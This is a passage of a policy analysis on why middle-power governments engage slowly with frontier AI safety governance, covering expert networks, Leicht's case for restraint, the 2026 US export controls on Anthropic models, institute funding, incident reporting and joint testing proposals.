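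Africa has AI policy experts. The African Union drew on dozens of them for its 2024 strategy, which sorts AI risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. In April 2025 more than 2,000 delegates attended a summit in Rwanda, and 49 of the union's 55 members endorsed the summit's declaration. But many of these countries seem to lack specialists in frontier risk, and some of their governments may have decided that electronic waste, unemployment or the loss of local languages matters more.

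### Canada and Kenya

Based on expertise alone, Canada should have been among the fastest governments to engage. It had an ambitious AI strategy in 2017, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and a tradition of neural network research at the University of Toronto. It also has people who work on international governance, such as Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) and runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

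Canada has a good record on research and diplomacy, but it never revived its AI bill. This fits one of the conditions in Cross's summary, that experts have more influence over technical stages of policymaking than over broad political beliefs. Evan Solomon's preference for economic benefit over regulation is such a belief. Canada's expert network may account for its research and diplomacy, but its lack of a frontier law cannot be due to a shortage of experts.

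In Kenya, the foreign connection, the last of the five steps, came first. Kenya became a founding member of the network of safety institutes because of an American decision, not because a large group of Kenyan specialists had sought partners abroad. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member and proposes a continent-wide institute that would work with universities and regulators in each country.

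Kenya's AI lawmaking also began with people from a neighbouring field. The Robotics Society of Kenya supplied the text of a 2023 bill that Okolo and Raji discuss. The bill would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and introduced licensing. Engineers who already know professional licensing may well propose more of it. Critics said the bill was too narrow and had no effective means of enforcement.

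The bill now in committee is much more ambitious. Schwab and colleagues count Nigeria's and Kenya's drafts among the most demanding in their sample, yet neither country publishes enough AI safety research to appear in ETO's top ten. A legislature can evidently draft strict duties without many specialists, perhaps by adapting foreign texts, but it would need far more of them to judge whether a developer had complied.

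### Whether experts come first

Expert networks may be a result of government engagement. Haas wrote that communities of specialists emerge and multiply as governments demand more information. Britain's taskforce gave academics a reason to work on evaluations, and its successor now pays researchers as far away as Cape Town. Non-technical AI safety jobs grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while the first summits and institutes were being set up and philanthropic money was available.

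In some cases, timing can show whether specialists drive policy or official demand creates their activity. Australian advocates asked for an institute before the government wanted one, so official demand did not create that campaign. Germany had a large body of research for years without an institute, which suggests that experts are not enough without demand from ministers. India may provide a better test. Its yearly output of AI safety articles grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but it has only one binding provision on general-purpose AI. If specialists drive policy, India should start to do more on frontier risk over the next few years, and the first signs should be researchers moving into ministries.

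### Whom the experts represent

Cross argues that personal ties and shared training do more to make a community persuasive than recognised expertise does. A group whose members took the same courses, won the same fellowships and rely on the same donors could therefore be very persuasive and still share a blind spot.

Careers in AI safety overlap, as they always will in a field of about 1,100 people. More than a tenth of the fellows in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* went on to another fellowship. One staff member at AI Safety South Africa also directs the national branch of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and previously taught for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation based abroad. None of this is improper, but an official who consults three organisations may hear the same opinion from all of them.

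Foreign funding can also give local researchers a reason to study what the donor cares about. A donor in California or London may pay for research on loss of control but not on environmental damage, which the African Union put among its four main risks. Cross reports a related criticism of epistemic communities in general, that their members' views may reflect their own careers or their home country's strategic interests more than their professional knowledge.

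Foreign-funded advice can still be correct, and a government that rejected it would often be left with advice from companies. A government can judge a group's independence by checking whether its priorities change when its funder does, and whether it ever publishes findings that its funder or allies dislike. South Africa's review panel draws on a wider range of professions than a frontier safety group would, but it has to repair a general AI policy and may have little time for frontier models.

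## Dependence on foreign developers, and the case for restraint

A government may engage slowly because it lacks money, staff, political attention or expert advice. A government that has all of these may still choose to hold back because it relies on American companies for its AI and expects that its own rules would achieve little or cost too much. In that case, more funding or briefings would not change that decision.

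### Inability, indifference and restraint

A government shows deliberate restraint when it considers a measure it could carry out, then rejects or postpones it for a reason. This differs from inability, where the government wants to govern frontier AI but lacks the means, and from indifference, where it has the means but has never seriously considered using them.

All three can leave the same gap in a country's laws, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

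| | Evidence from before the decision | What should make the government act |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Refused budget requests, unfilled posts | Money, staff or access to models |
| Indifference | No internal analysis and no official in charge | An incident, a new minister or public pressure |
| Restraint | A written comparison of options, with a reason for holding back | The end of that reason, such as a settled trade dispute |

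A government's later behaviour is often a better guide to why it did not act than the reasons it gives, because a minister can invent a reason afterwards. If a government says it is waiting for an agreed test but still does nothing once the test exists, it was probably indifferent.

India has documented its restraint on one narrow point. Its national AI guidelines propose a database where firms could report incidents without risking a penalty, and a central bank committee recommended similar leniency so that financial firms would report incidents quickly. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties. Officials can later check whether the leniency worked by counting how many firms report.

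### The case against regulating developers from abroad

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes the fullest case for restraint. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the essay for AI safety advocates, but a minister could use the same reasoning. Combined with his other essays, it gives this argument:

1. Middle powers cannot bind American developers.
2. Trying to bind them risks retaliation or lost access to their models.
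3. Access to frontier models is becoming essential to a country's economy and security.
4. Middle powers should therefore concentrate on securing access and governing how people use AI.

#### Whether middle powers can bind American developers

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which he thinks reflects the best and worst assumptions of 2023. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice well made, but expects that any developer who found a requirement too burdensome would ask the US administration to intervene. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing the wider law.

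He also doubts that the EU can repeat its success with the GDPR, its data-protection law. In his account, foreign regulation works best when mid-level officials negotiate it out of public view and companies adapt before opposition forms. Governments now treat AI as a strategic question, so opposition starts much earlier. He is even more sceptical of international agreements, because the UN has no power over a major state that refuses to cooperate.

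Leicht concedes, however, that if a market is vital to a developer, the conditions for entering it can change how the company builds its models. His objection is therefore mainly about whether the EU would withstand American pressure, and nobody will know until the AI Office tries to enforce a costly requirement. His premise is much more convincing for Chile or Kenya, whose markets a developer could do without.

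Schwab and colleagues reply instead that many of the gaps they found are domestic. If a country's evaluation body has no power to act on its findings, the country could attach legal consequences to those findings without an international agreement. The Dubai financial centre has already made a similar fix. Its 2023 rules restricted certain commercial uses of AI, and in 2026 it added a certification framework to check compliance.

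This reply refutes the claim that middle powers can do nothing useful alone, but not Leicht's premise, because a domestic law of this kind could stop a bank from using a dangerous model but not a Californian company from training it.

A Hoover Institution paper argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist, since the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. The argument supports Leicht's distinction between governing use and governing development, but it also applies to the United States, so leaving AI development to Washington would not guarantee that anyone controls it.

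Middle powers may also achieve through bargaining what they cannot achieve through regulation. The research group Forethought proposes that they preserve their economic and military leverage, then use it to insist that any superintelligent model refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. The plan depends on keeping that leverage while AI advances very quickly, which Leicht thinks will be difficult.

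#### Retaliation and neglected markets

Canada's decision to abandon its digital services tax shows that American trade pressure can work. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht listed tariffs, reduced intelligence sharing, and limits on chips and coding tools as ways Washington might respond if allies tried to build a rival frontier model. A duty to report incidents would threaten American interests far less, so the same response seems less likely. To show that fear of retaliation explains why a country has no frontier AI law, a researcher would need evidence that ministers had considered one and dropped it because of a threat they took seriously.

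A developer could also give low priority to a country with demanding rules without any pressure from the US government. Selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce computing power. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that the size of a country's market therefore gives it less bargaining power than before. If a company can earn as much from using its chips to serve Texas as to serve Chile, a costly Chilean rule gives it a reason to serve Texas first.

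Some rules burden foreign developers more than others. A Chilean requirement to submit a safety report that a developer already writes for California would add very little work, while a separate Chilean test before release could delay a launch. Fear of losing access to foreign models is therefore a better reason to copy foreign requirements than to have none.

#### How Washington restricted access in 2026

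Foreign access to frontier models became less secure in 2026. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos cybersecurity model to a small group of organisations. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first list included no firm or government outside the United States, and Washington intervened when the company wanted to expand it. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release.

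Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy (2026) recounts in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the US government cut off all foreign access less than two weeks afterwards.

The order of 12 June covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's older models remained available.

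About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

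These events support Leicht's claim that access is fragile, but they do not show that regulation endangers it. Users in Japan, which has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, lost Fable at the same time as users in the EU. Britain places no duties on frontier developers, yet its institute temporarily lost access to unreleased models that autumn.

The reason for the June order suggests that better safety work could protect access. The US government acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, and lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks. Leicht recommends that countries improve their defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and secure their data centres, so that the United States has less reason to restrict exports.

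#### How essential frontier access is

Leicht gives three reasons why a merely good model may not be enough. Companies may lose business to rivals with better AI, governments may be overwhelmed by AI-generated filings and legal challenges, and attackers may have stronger models than defenders. Cybersecurity is his best example, because how good a defender's model needs to be depends on the attacker's model.

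The case is weaker where the speed of physical production limits progress. In the interview with Reed, Leicht accepted that a few months' lead in discovering a new material may matter little if it takes 24 months to manufacture anything from it. He expects the lead to become more valuable as factories automate and companies use the results in further research.

Substack writer guywj objects in *The Future's Not Set* that AI could split into specialised models and hardware, which would make concentrating on the frontier a serious mistake. Freely downloadable models could also make access less important, and the best Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Leicht replies that companies just behind the frontier are finding it harder to pay for enough computing power, and that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release. Whether a lasting gap opens is an empirical question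 that a government can't settle by choosing a strategy.

Even if access is essential, a country does not necessarily need less governance. Leicht warns that a supplier can raise its prices, ration its service or cut an importer off. He recommends making it easy to switch suppliers, buying from several, and keeping a weaker model from a close ally as a last resort. To follow this advice, a government has to test which models can safely replace one another. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers need enough capacity of their own to preserve their choices, without trying to become self-sufficient.

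#### What governing use leaves out

Leicht wants safety advocates to work on national defences against misuse and on the economic damage AI could do. He thinks criminals will target rich countries whose governments have prepared too little. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

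This work is valuable even if the rest of Leicht's argument is wrong. But rules on use cannot make a developer remove a dangerous ability during training, and a country that leaves rules on training to Washington accepts whatever level of risk the American government allows. Leicht answers that the country has to accept that risk anyway.

He also argues that advocates must choose, because they have few skilled people and lose credibility at home when they seem to put global aims above the national interest. The trade-off is less severe for a government, because an industry ministry can negotiate access to a model while a safety institute tests it. The two efforts may help each other, since a government that understands a model can negotiate more precisely about how to use it.

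### Whether governments are following this strategy

A government that accepted Leicht's argument would place few duties on developers and would instead regulate use, strengthen defences and negotiate access. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers have largely shifted to this approach already, because most of their rules concern the use of AI by public bodies, platforms and financial firms. This result is consistent with deliberate restraint, but also with the simpler explanation that governments extended existing laws.

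Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the only laws outside the EU that would require providers to assess systemic risk, evaluate their models and report incidents. Three of the four are in the lower half of Schwab and colleagues' composite ranking, while several countries with stronger AI industries have chosen voluntary approaches. This pattern could also point to restraint, since countries with more AI investment to lose may be more careful about regulating.

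The pattern is weak evidence, though. None of the four bills has passed, and drafting a demanding bill is easy. South Korea has passed a binding law despite its strong AI industry. Schwab and colleagues treat the relationship as a question for later research.

Accounts by Leicht and Winter-Levy suggest that indifference is more common among middle powers than strategic restraint. In an earlier essay on how middle powers could find a place in an AI economy, Leicht wrote that countries from Germany and France to Japan and South Korea lacked both a plan and the motivation to make one. Winter-Levy likewise observed in October 2026 that many governments had yet to make serious moves of any kind. Both were writing about AI strategy in general, so a government could still have a considered position on safety rules.

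Australia's decision to shelve its guardrails comes closer to restraint, because the government had a developed proposal and gave reasons for not proceeding. It reversed that decision after the OpenAI breach, which suggests that its reasons were conditional.

### Switzerland and the spread of EU rules

A government may also hold back because it expects another jurisdiction's law to protect its citizens. Schwab and colleagues' dataset includes one Swiss document, which contains prohibitions but nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting. Expert reviewers attributed this to the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not establish whether Swiss officials deliberately held back.

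The AI Act applies directly in France, but Switzerland benefits from it only if a developer changes its product to satisfy the EU and then offers the same product to Swiss users.

Researchers disagree about how often developers will extend the safeguards one jurisdiction requires to customers elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's (2026) case against expecting this, which compares AI with data protection. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild how they collected, processed and stored data, and keeping a weaker system for other countries then made no economic sense. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes. A company can give European customers full risk assessments and give customers elsewhere only the minimum.

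Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changing the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) goes further and argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the whole model and making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

The two positions are largely compatible. Suppose that, to satisfy the EU, a developer trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons. It would gain little by training a more dangerous version for Switzerland, so Swiss users would probably get the safer one. But the developer could easily send its risk assessment to EU regulators without sharing it with the Swiss government.

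Some safeguards are also easy to vary between customers. Mondaq reports that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered the two versions to different customers, so a developer could in principle vary safeguards by country too. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for safety measures built into training than for those a company adds afterwards.

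Relying on EU law therefore gives Switzerland some protection but little information. The AI Act does not require model providers to report serious incidents to Swiss authorities. Switzerland also has no vote on the Act, and if the EU weakened it under American pressure, Switzerland would be less protected too.

A non-member could get more from the arrangement by collecting its own incident reports using the Code's categories and sharing them with the AI Office. The Office could then order a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict a model's sale. Iradukunda warns that in partnerships like this, the side with more resources tends to set the agenda.

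### Waiting for tests and standards made elsewhere

Waiting has some advantages. A government that acts early may write an unreliable test or an outdated threshold into law, and it has to pay for work that others may soon publish. The EU and South Korea already use different compute thresholds, so a third country that chose its own could add to the confusion. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the 127 prohibitions in their sample specifies the capability level at which it takes effect, so a government acting now has little to copy.

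Some governments have settled a principle in their policy documents but postponed the details. Singapore's generative AI framework recommends reporting serious incidents above a certain threshold but does not set the threshold. Brazil's draft AI law leaves the deadline for incident reports to an authority that has yet to set one. This is closer to restraint than to indifference, provided that someone is responsible for settling the details.

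The case for waiting is weaker for evaluation than it used to be. METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, now examine frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. METR also helps the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Evaluators complain that their access is inconsistent and that they get days to work when they need weeks. A law that guaranteed access could solve that problem, which better methods would not.

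Incident reporting depends even less on new science. A hospital can report that an AI system injured a patient before anyone agrees on how to measure dangerous capabilities, as long as the law defines a serious incident. The OECD has already published a definition. According to Christoph, companies also develop their own ways of complying while governments wait, and these become expensive to change.

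A government that is deliberately waiting should have staff following the foreign work and a date or event that would make it reconsider, because otherwise its waiting is hard to distinguish from neglect.

### What four possible futures imply for governance

How much a government should invest in governance depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie co-authors build four scenarios from two variables: the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. They describe Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The table places the other three by inference from their names, and its last column applies the scenarios to governance.

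| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Implication for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Negotiate access for testers before relying on a large institute |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Build trusted testing teams and secure facilities to qualify for better access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Prioritise defences, incident reporting and rules that officials can update quickly |
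| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use purchasing power and ordinary legislation, and adopt tested standards |

In Chokepoint World, developers prevent rivals from copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and Washington restricts the strongest systems. Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers should find a position in the AI supply chain where cutting them off would harm whoever did it. This scenario best supports Leicht's argument, because a middle power would badly need access and have little influence as a customer. Even a well-funded national institute would have few frontier models to test unless the government had negotiated access in advance.

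A small frontier premium would weaken the case for restraint. If open models were nearly as good as the best closed ones, a government could test them without permission and switch suppliers if a company objected to its rules. The government would also have more reason to prepare for misuse, because dangerous abilities would spread more widely.

The two variables are not independent, and the world may move from one scenario to another. Winter-Levy recommends that governments unsure which scenario is coming gather information, keep their options open and guard against the most dangerous outcomes. By that standard, a small testing team and a duty to report incidents make sense in all four scenarios. A large institute is a riskier investment because its value depends on whether foreign companies and governments let it examine the models.

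## What advocates and researchers propose

In April 2026 the Australian MP Kate Chaney asked her government to spend up to A$100 million a year on its AI Safety Institute, which would pay people to test models for danger. Two months later Anton Leicht estimated that a group of American allies could build their own frontier model for about US$500 billion over four years. Both were responding to most countries' reliance on AI built by foreign companies.

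Each proposal also relies on an assumption about why governments are slow. A larger budget helps only if an institute lacks money, and briefing ministers helps only if they have not yet heard the case for engaging.

### A larger budget for Australia's institute

Chaney's maximum is about thirteen times the institute's current average of A$7.5 million a year. In Pearls and Irritations, she compared it with a federal budget of A$735 billion. It would be about one dollar in every 7,350, which Australia can clearly afford, but how the institute could use the money is less certain.

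Chaney wants to build a concentrated centre of expertise, attract leading researchers and engineers, and have the institute work directly with developers on tests and standards. She does not say how many people this would take. If half the budget went on staff, at A$400,000 a year for each specialist including overheads, it would pay for 125 people, about a fifth of the roughly 600 who work full time on technical AI safety worldwide. Australia could hire that many only by recruiting from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and training them. When the government announced its AI safety regulator in November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised the same difficulty. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked, according to Information Age.

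Chaney's figure of A$100 million would nearly have matched the British institute's yearly budget in April. If Britain spreads the institute's extra £120 million evenly over four years, Chaney's figure would be a little under three-fifths of the new yearly budget.

Her main evidence is that Britain's well-funded institute gets early access to models. But the American testing centre has very little money. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at US$10 million a year, yet an American executive order still asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. The developers' home government evidently does not need a large budget to ask for access. Access has not made the centre strong, however. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

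Australia has made some progress without British levels of funding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* lists memorandums of understanding with frontier developers among the institute's activities. But a memorandum does not guarantee early access, and Chaney wrote in April that Australia had been given no chance to test Anthropic's Mythos.

Chaney also argues on economic grounds that a government with its own experts is less likely to overregulate. Some estimates suggest that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, and the institute would cover its cost if it raised that gain by a tenth of one percent. But the estimate is for AI as a whole, and she does not estimate how much an institute would contribute. She also claims, plausibly but without an example, that testing and compliance businesses gather around strong institutions.

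The best argument for more money may be that the planned AI safety law would give the institute evaluations to carry out, an argument Chaney could not have used in April. Mayger (2026) reported in November, in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, that the government was still writing the bills. Raising funding first to A$20 million or A$30 million a year would let the government see whether the institute can fill the posts before committing to the rest.

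### Giving test results and incident reports a consequence

Rewriting an institution's duties costs less than building a new institution, although it uses up parliamentary time. Schwab and colleagues regard the gap between those who test models and those who can punish companies as a fault in the mandates that governments wrote. They found four ways of organising evaluation:

- The EU places the duty on the developer.
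- Britain, Japan and Canada test models themselves, with the developer's agreement.
- Singapore and India publish methods and leave others to apply them.
- Australia and the UAE rely on bodies that already had authority over the firms concerned.

Parliament would have to take several steps to attach consequences to the British institute's findings. It would have to name a regulator to receive them, define how serious a finding must be to require a response, and set a deadline for responding. It would also have to give that regulator some power over model providers, because Ofcom has none. Granting that power would amount to passing a frontier AI law, so the reform is larger than it first appears.

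The EU already connects evaluation with enforcement, but it started too recently to show that this works. The AI Office is short of resources, and Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's warning that developers could end up leading the implementation of the Code of Practice. Giving an understaffed regulator more findings to act on could simply lengthen its backlog. Developers may also share less with testers who report to a regulator, even if the testers only have to report grave dangers.

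Governments could reform incident reporting sooner. A complete reporting duty has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Banks often already have to report outages to a financial supervisor by a deadline and face consequences if they don't, so lawmakers would mainly have to widen the trigger to cover serious AI failures. Brazil's National Council of Justice included all four elements in its resolution on AI in the courts, so a sectoral body can evidently create such a duty.

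Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but lets the developer judge whether it matters enough to report. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial firms are stricter, calling for a report whenever there is concern that an incident may occur. The Korean approach would give a supervisor earlier warning but also more false alarms.

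Incident reports from different sectors are useful together only if they are comparable. The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for what an incident report should contain, which could serve as a common form for hospitals, banks and courts. A government would then need an office to compare the reports. A handful of analysts could probably do this, so even a country with a small budget could afford it.

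Existing supervisors would still not reach most frontier developers. Okolo and Raji, whom Schwab and colleagues cite on this point, observe that a country relying on sectoral supervisors can act faster and put real pressure on firms, but its measures are less permanent. A supervisor can withdraw its guidance without a vote in parliament.

### Shared testing and the UK–Norway statement

Countries that cannot afford a full testing team could divide the work. The international network of institutes has already run joint exercises on foundation models, on how AI performs in different languages, and on AI agents, including the risks of data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Australian researchers contributed to several of them, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. These exercises are better evidence of cooperation than a declaration because the participants produced tests.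 However, the exercises aim to improve measurement methods, and taking part does not necessarily give a country access to an unreleased model.

Agreements between two governments can go further, but many are loosely worded. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office statement in Oslo on 12 November 2026. They "committed to explore" cooperation in six areas:

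1. computing infrastructure and new AI hardware;
2. military uses of AI, through Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI;
3. security, testing and evaluation, through the British institute and AI Norway, with the two countries' cybersecurity agencies;
4. international governance, including rules for advanced AI;
5. policies that support research and innovation;
6. the combination of AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics.

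Neither government has to do much under the statement. It creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law, and any cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and "available resources". The ministers agreed to stay in regular contact and named the ministries that will coordinate the work. The two sides would share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but the statement includes no budget, deadline or promise of a joint test.

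That could still save Norway time by letting it learn from British methods and mistakes. But only the third and fourth areas deal mainly with AI risk, and officials could fulfil the spirit of the statement by working on computing and defence alone. A joint evaluation published by both governments, or a Norwegian team working inside the British institute, would be much stronger evidence of engagement than the signature.

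Britain's memorandum with Australia, signed in Canberra on 25 May, focuses on the institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share information on frontier capabilities, conduct research and develop testing methods. The memorandum also allows for staff exchanges.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends preparing the network for emergencies by using it to share information about threats and support rapid response teams that work across borders. It also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for confidential talks during a crisis. The paper draws on the cyberattacks of 2017, when a worm disrupted English hospitals and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. Governments needed trusted technical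 contacts immediately and had no time to establish them.

Chatham House acknowledges that the network was not designed for political action. Its members would have to agree beforehand on who may see confidential findings and who can ask for help. The United States is nominally a member, but the disarray at its testing centre would make it an uncertain partner in an emergency. Members also cannot share information that none of them has. If the US government again kept unreleased models from the British institute, the smaller members that rely on the institute's findings would lose that information too.

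### Campaigns and open letters

Advocates who blame slow engagement on a lack of political attention try to raise frontier AI with ministers and members of parliament. Australia is a good place to check whether this works, because the same campaign made two requests there and obtained only one.

In March 2025, Australian AI experts published an open letter calling for a safety institute and an Australian AI Act. A month later, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) also argued for the institute, partly by comparing Australia with its allies. It stated that Australia alone had not met its commitments from the Seoul summit. This was unfair, since Germany had also signed and had no institute either.

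The government announced an institute that November and shelved its mandatory guardrails a week later. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* notes that the institute followed years of advocacy by experts, industry groups and some politicians. The letter may have helped, but its signatories' reputation cannot explain why the government accepted one request and not the other, because the same people made both.

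The two requests differed in the opposition they faced. The Strategist article had warned that an AI Act might have a "rocky political path", but argued that an institute would carry no such political risk. In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had complained to President Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk models. The complaint shows that companies sought American pressure, but not that Australia gave way to it. The outcome suggests that campaigns work best when few organised interests oppose the measure, which is not usually the case for a frontier AI law.

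Events may do more than campaigns to get ministers' attention. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares, an American campaigner who had long struggled to interest lawmakers. After the Hugging Face attack and a prominent researcher's resignation, Soares arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with questions. The same newsletter reports that a book on extinction risk had already persuaded another member, Greg Casar, so he was ready to respond when the news broke.

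These anecdotes are American and come from a campaigner, who is not neutral about whether campaigning works. But they fit Kingdon's account, in which advocates prepare a proposal and wait for an event that makes politicians want one. On that view, a campaign that seems to achieve nothing for two years may still determine what a government adopts in the third, so nobody can judge a campaign fairly from the months just after a letter.

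A better evaluation would use meeting records and dated documents to compare what advocates asked for with what officials had already drafted. If a clause appeared in a campaign's proposal, then in a minister's briefing, and then in a bill, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the order of public announcements.

### Fellowships and secondments

Some advocates and researchers propose fellowships, which train people to work on AI safety or policy, and secondments, which lend an official or researcher to another organisation for a fixed period. They assume that governments are slow because decision-makers have access to too few specialists.

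Tracking where former fellows work does not show that hiring them changed what a government did. Many fellows were probably already headed for careers in the field, so counting their later jobs overstates the effect of the training.

Competitive fellowship programmes could measure their effect by following applicants who narrowly missed a place as well as those who narrowly got one. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. If the accepted applicants were much more likely to work for a government three years later, the fellowship probably made a difference. A programme with ten places a year would have to pool its results over several years or with other programmes.

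Through a staff exchange, an Australian tester could spend six months at the British institute, learning how it handles unreleased models and whom to call afterwards. But a small institute would lose a scarce specialist during the exchange, and perhaps for good if the host pays better. Requiring staff to return for a minimum period would protect the smaller institute but might put off good candidates.

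The Australian Computer Society has proposed that the government set clear capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. This would help a minister judge whether an evaluator is competent. But requirements written too narrowly could exclude capable people from a field that is too new to have standard qualifications.

### Trading computing capacity for access

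The most expensive proposals for middle powers are about dependence, and most of them aim to secure AI rather than to govern its dangers. Leicht's preferred short-term plan is a trade. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he describes a deal that would work roughly as follows:

1. A country offers a developer a large data centre, ideally about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.
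2. In return, the developer guarantees that the country's market will get the same models as the American market.
3. If Washington later considers restricting exports, the developer has contracts and computing capacity abroad to protect, and so lobbies for an exemption.

Developers might accept because they are short of computing power to answer users' requests. They may also want to spread their data centres beyond one country, where local opposition could block them. Speed is essential, since Leicht says a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build. He expects big cloud companies to pay for most of the construction. The host country would have to find the electricity, relax some planning rules and deal with unhappy neighbours.

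Leicht would rather governments dealt with companies than with Washington. He cites Britain's technology agreement with the United States as a warning. American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI then pulled back from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. OpenAI's decision also weakens the case for his alternative, because it shows that a company can change its plans too.

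No country has yet tested the full bargain. The UAE struggled to persuade Washington to export the chips and could not ask for much more. A Norwegian project had the beginnings of such an exchange, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over much of it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes the same bargain on the grounds that much of AI's economic value could go to countries that have the factories, workers and other inputs it needs, if they also have access to the models.

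The guarantee would also cover less than it seems to. It would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. It also would not cover models that a developer shares with only a few trusted organisations. Leicht thinks foreign firms and agencies would have to meet security standards set largely by Washington to get access to those. Chatham House's article on cyber threats is more sceptical. It finds only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks, and warns that close alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

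The basic deal does almost nothing for risk governance, because a safety institute would get the same finished product as any other customer. A government that offers a gigawatt of scarce power might be able to negotiate for more, such as a clause giving its testers access before release. But a country that hosts a developer's data centre also has more to lose by fining that developer.

### Building models together

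Some researchers want middle powers to stop relying on foreign frontier models altogether. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development (2025)* argues that mid-sized economies become dependent if they adopt foreign systems, but grow weaker than countries that adopt them if they hold back. It proposes that these economies pool computing power and develop competitive models together. Uppsala University (2026) suggests starting with a small group of countries that would contribute different resources and share costs, access and the main decisions.

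Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, takes a similar view of what real independence requires and dismisses lesser efforts as "sovereignty theatre". His US$500 billion estimate comes to US$125 billion a year, about a thousand times the increased annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Reed reports that Leicht expects the total to rise by about US$100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need some three million advanced Nvidia chips, and Washington could block their export. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share.

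*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) think tank, proposes that the EU make a cheaper start by forming a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would fund research into new kinds of AI, share computing facilities, and offer the results to poorer countries that now choose between American and Chinese products. Other members could use the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" if they helped pay for them and opened their own facilities in return.

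The plan depends on finding a less expensive route to the frontier. Brookings reports that the EU is seeking bids for up to seven gigafactories, and that the first should open around mid-2028. If each held 100,000 advanced chips, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate. ECFR hopes that bets on robotics or better algorithms will reduce the need for chips. Such a breakthrough is possible, but American and Chinese companies could copy it and use it with far more hardware.

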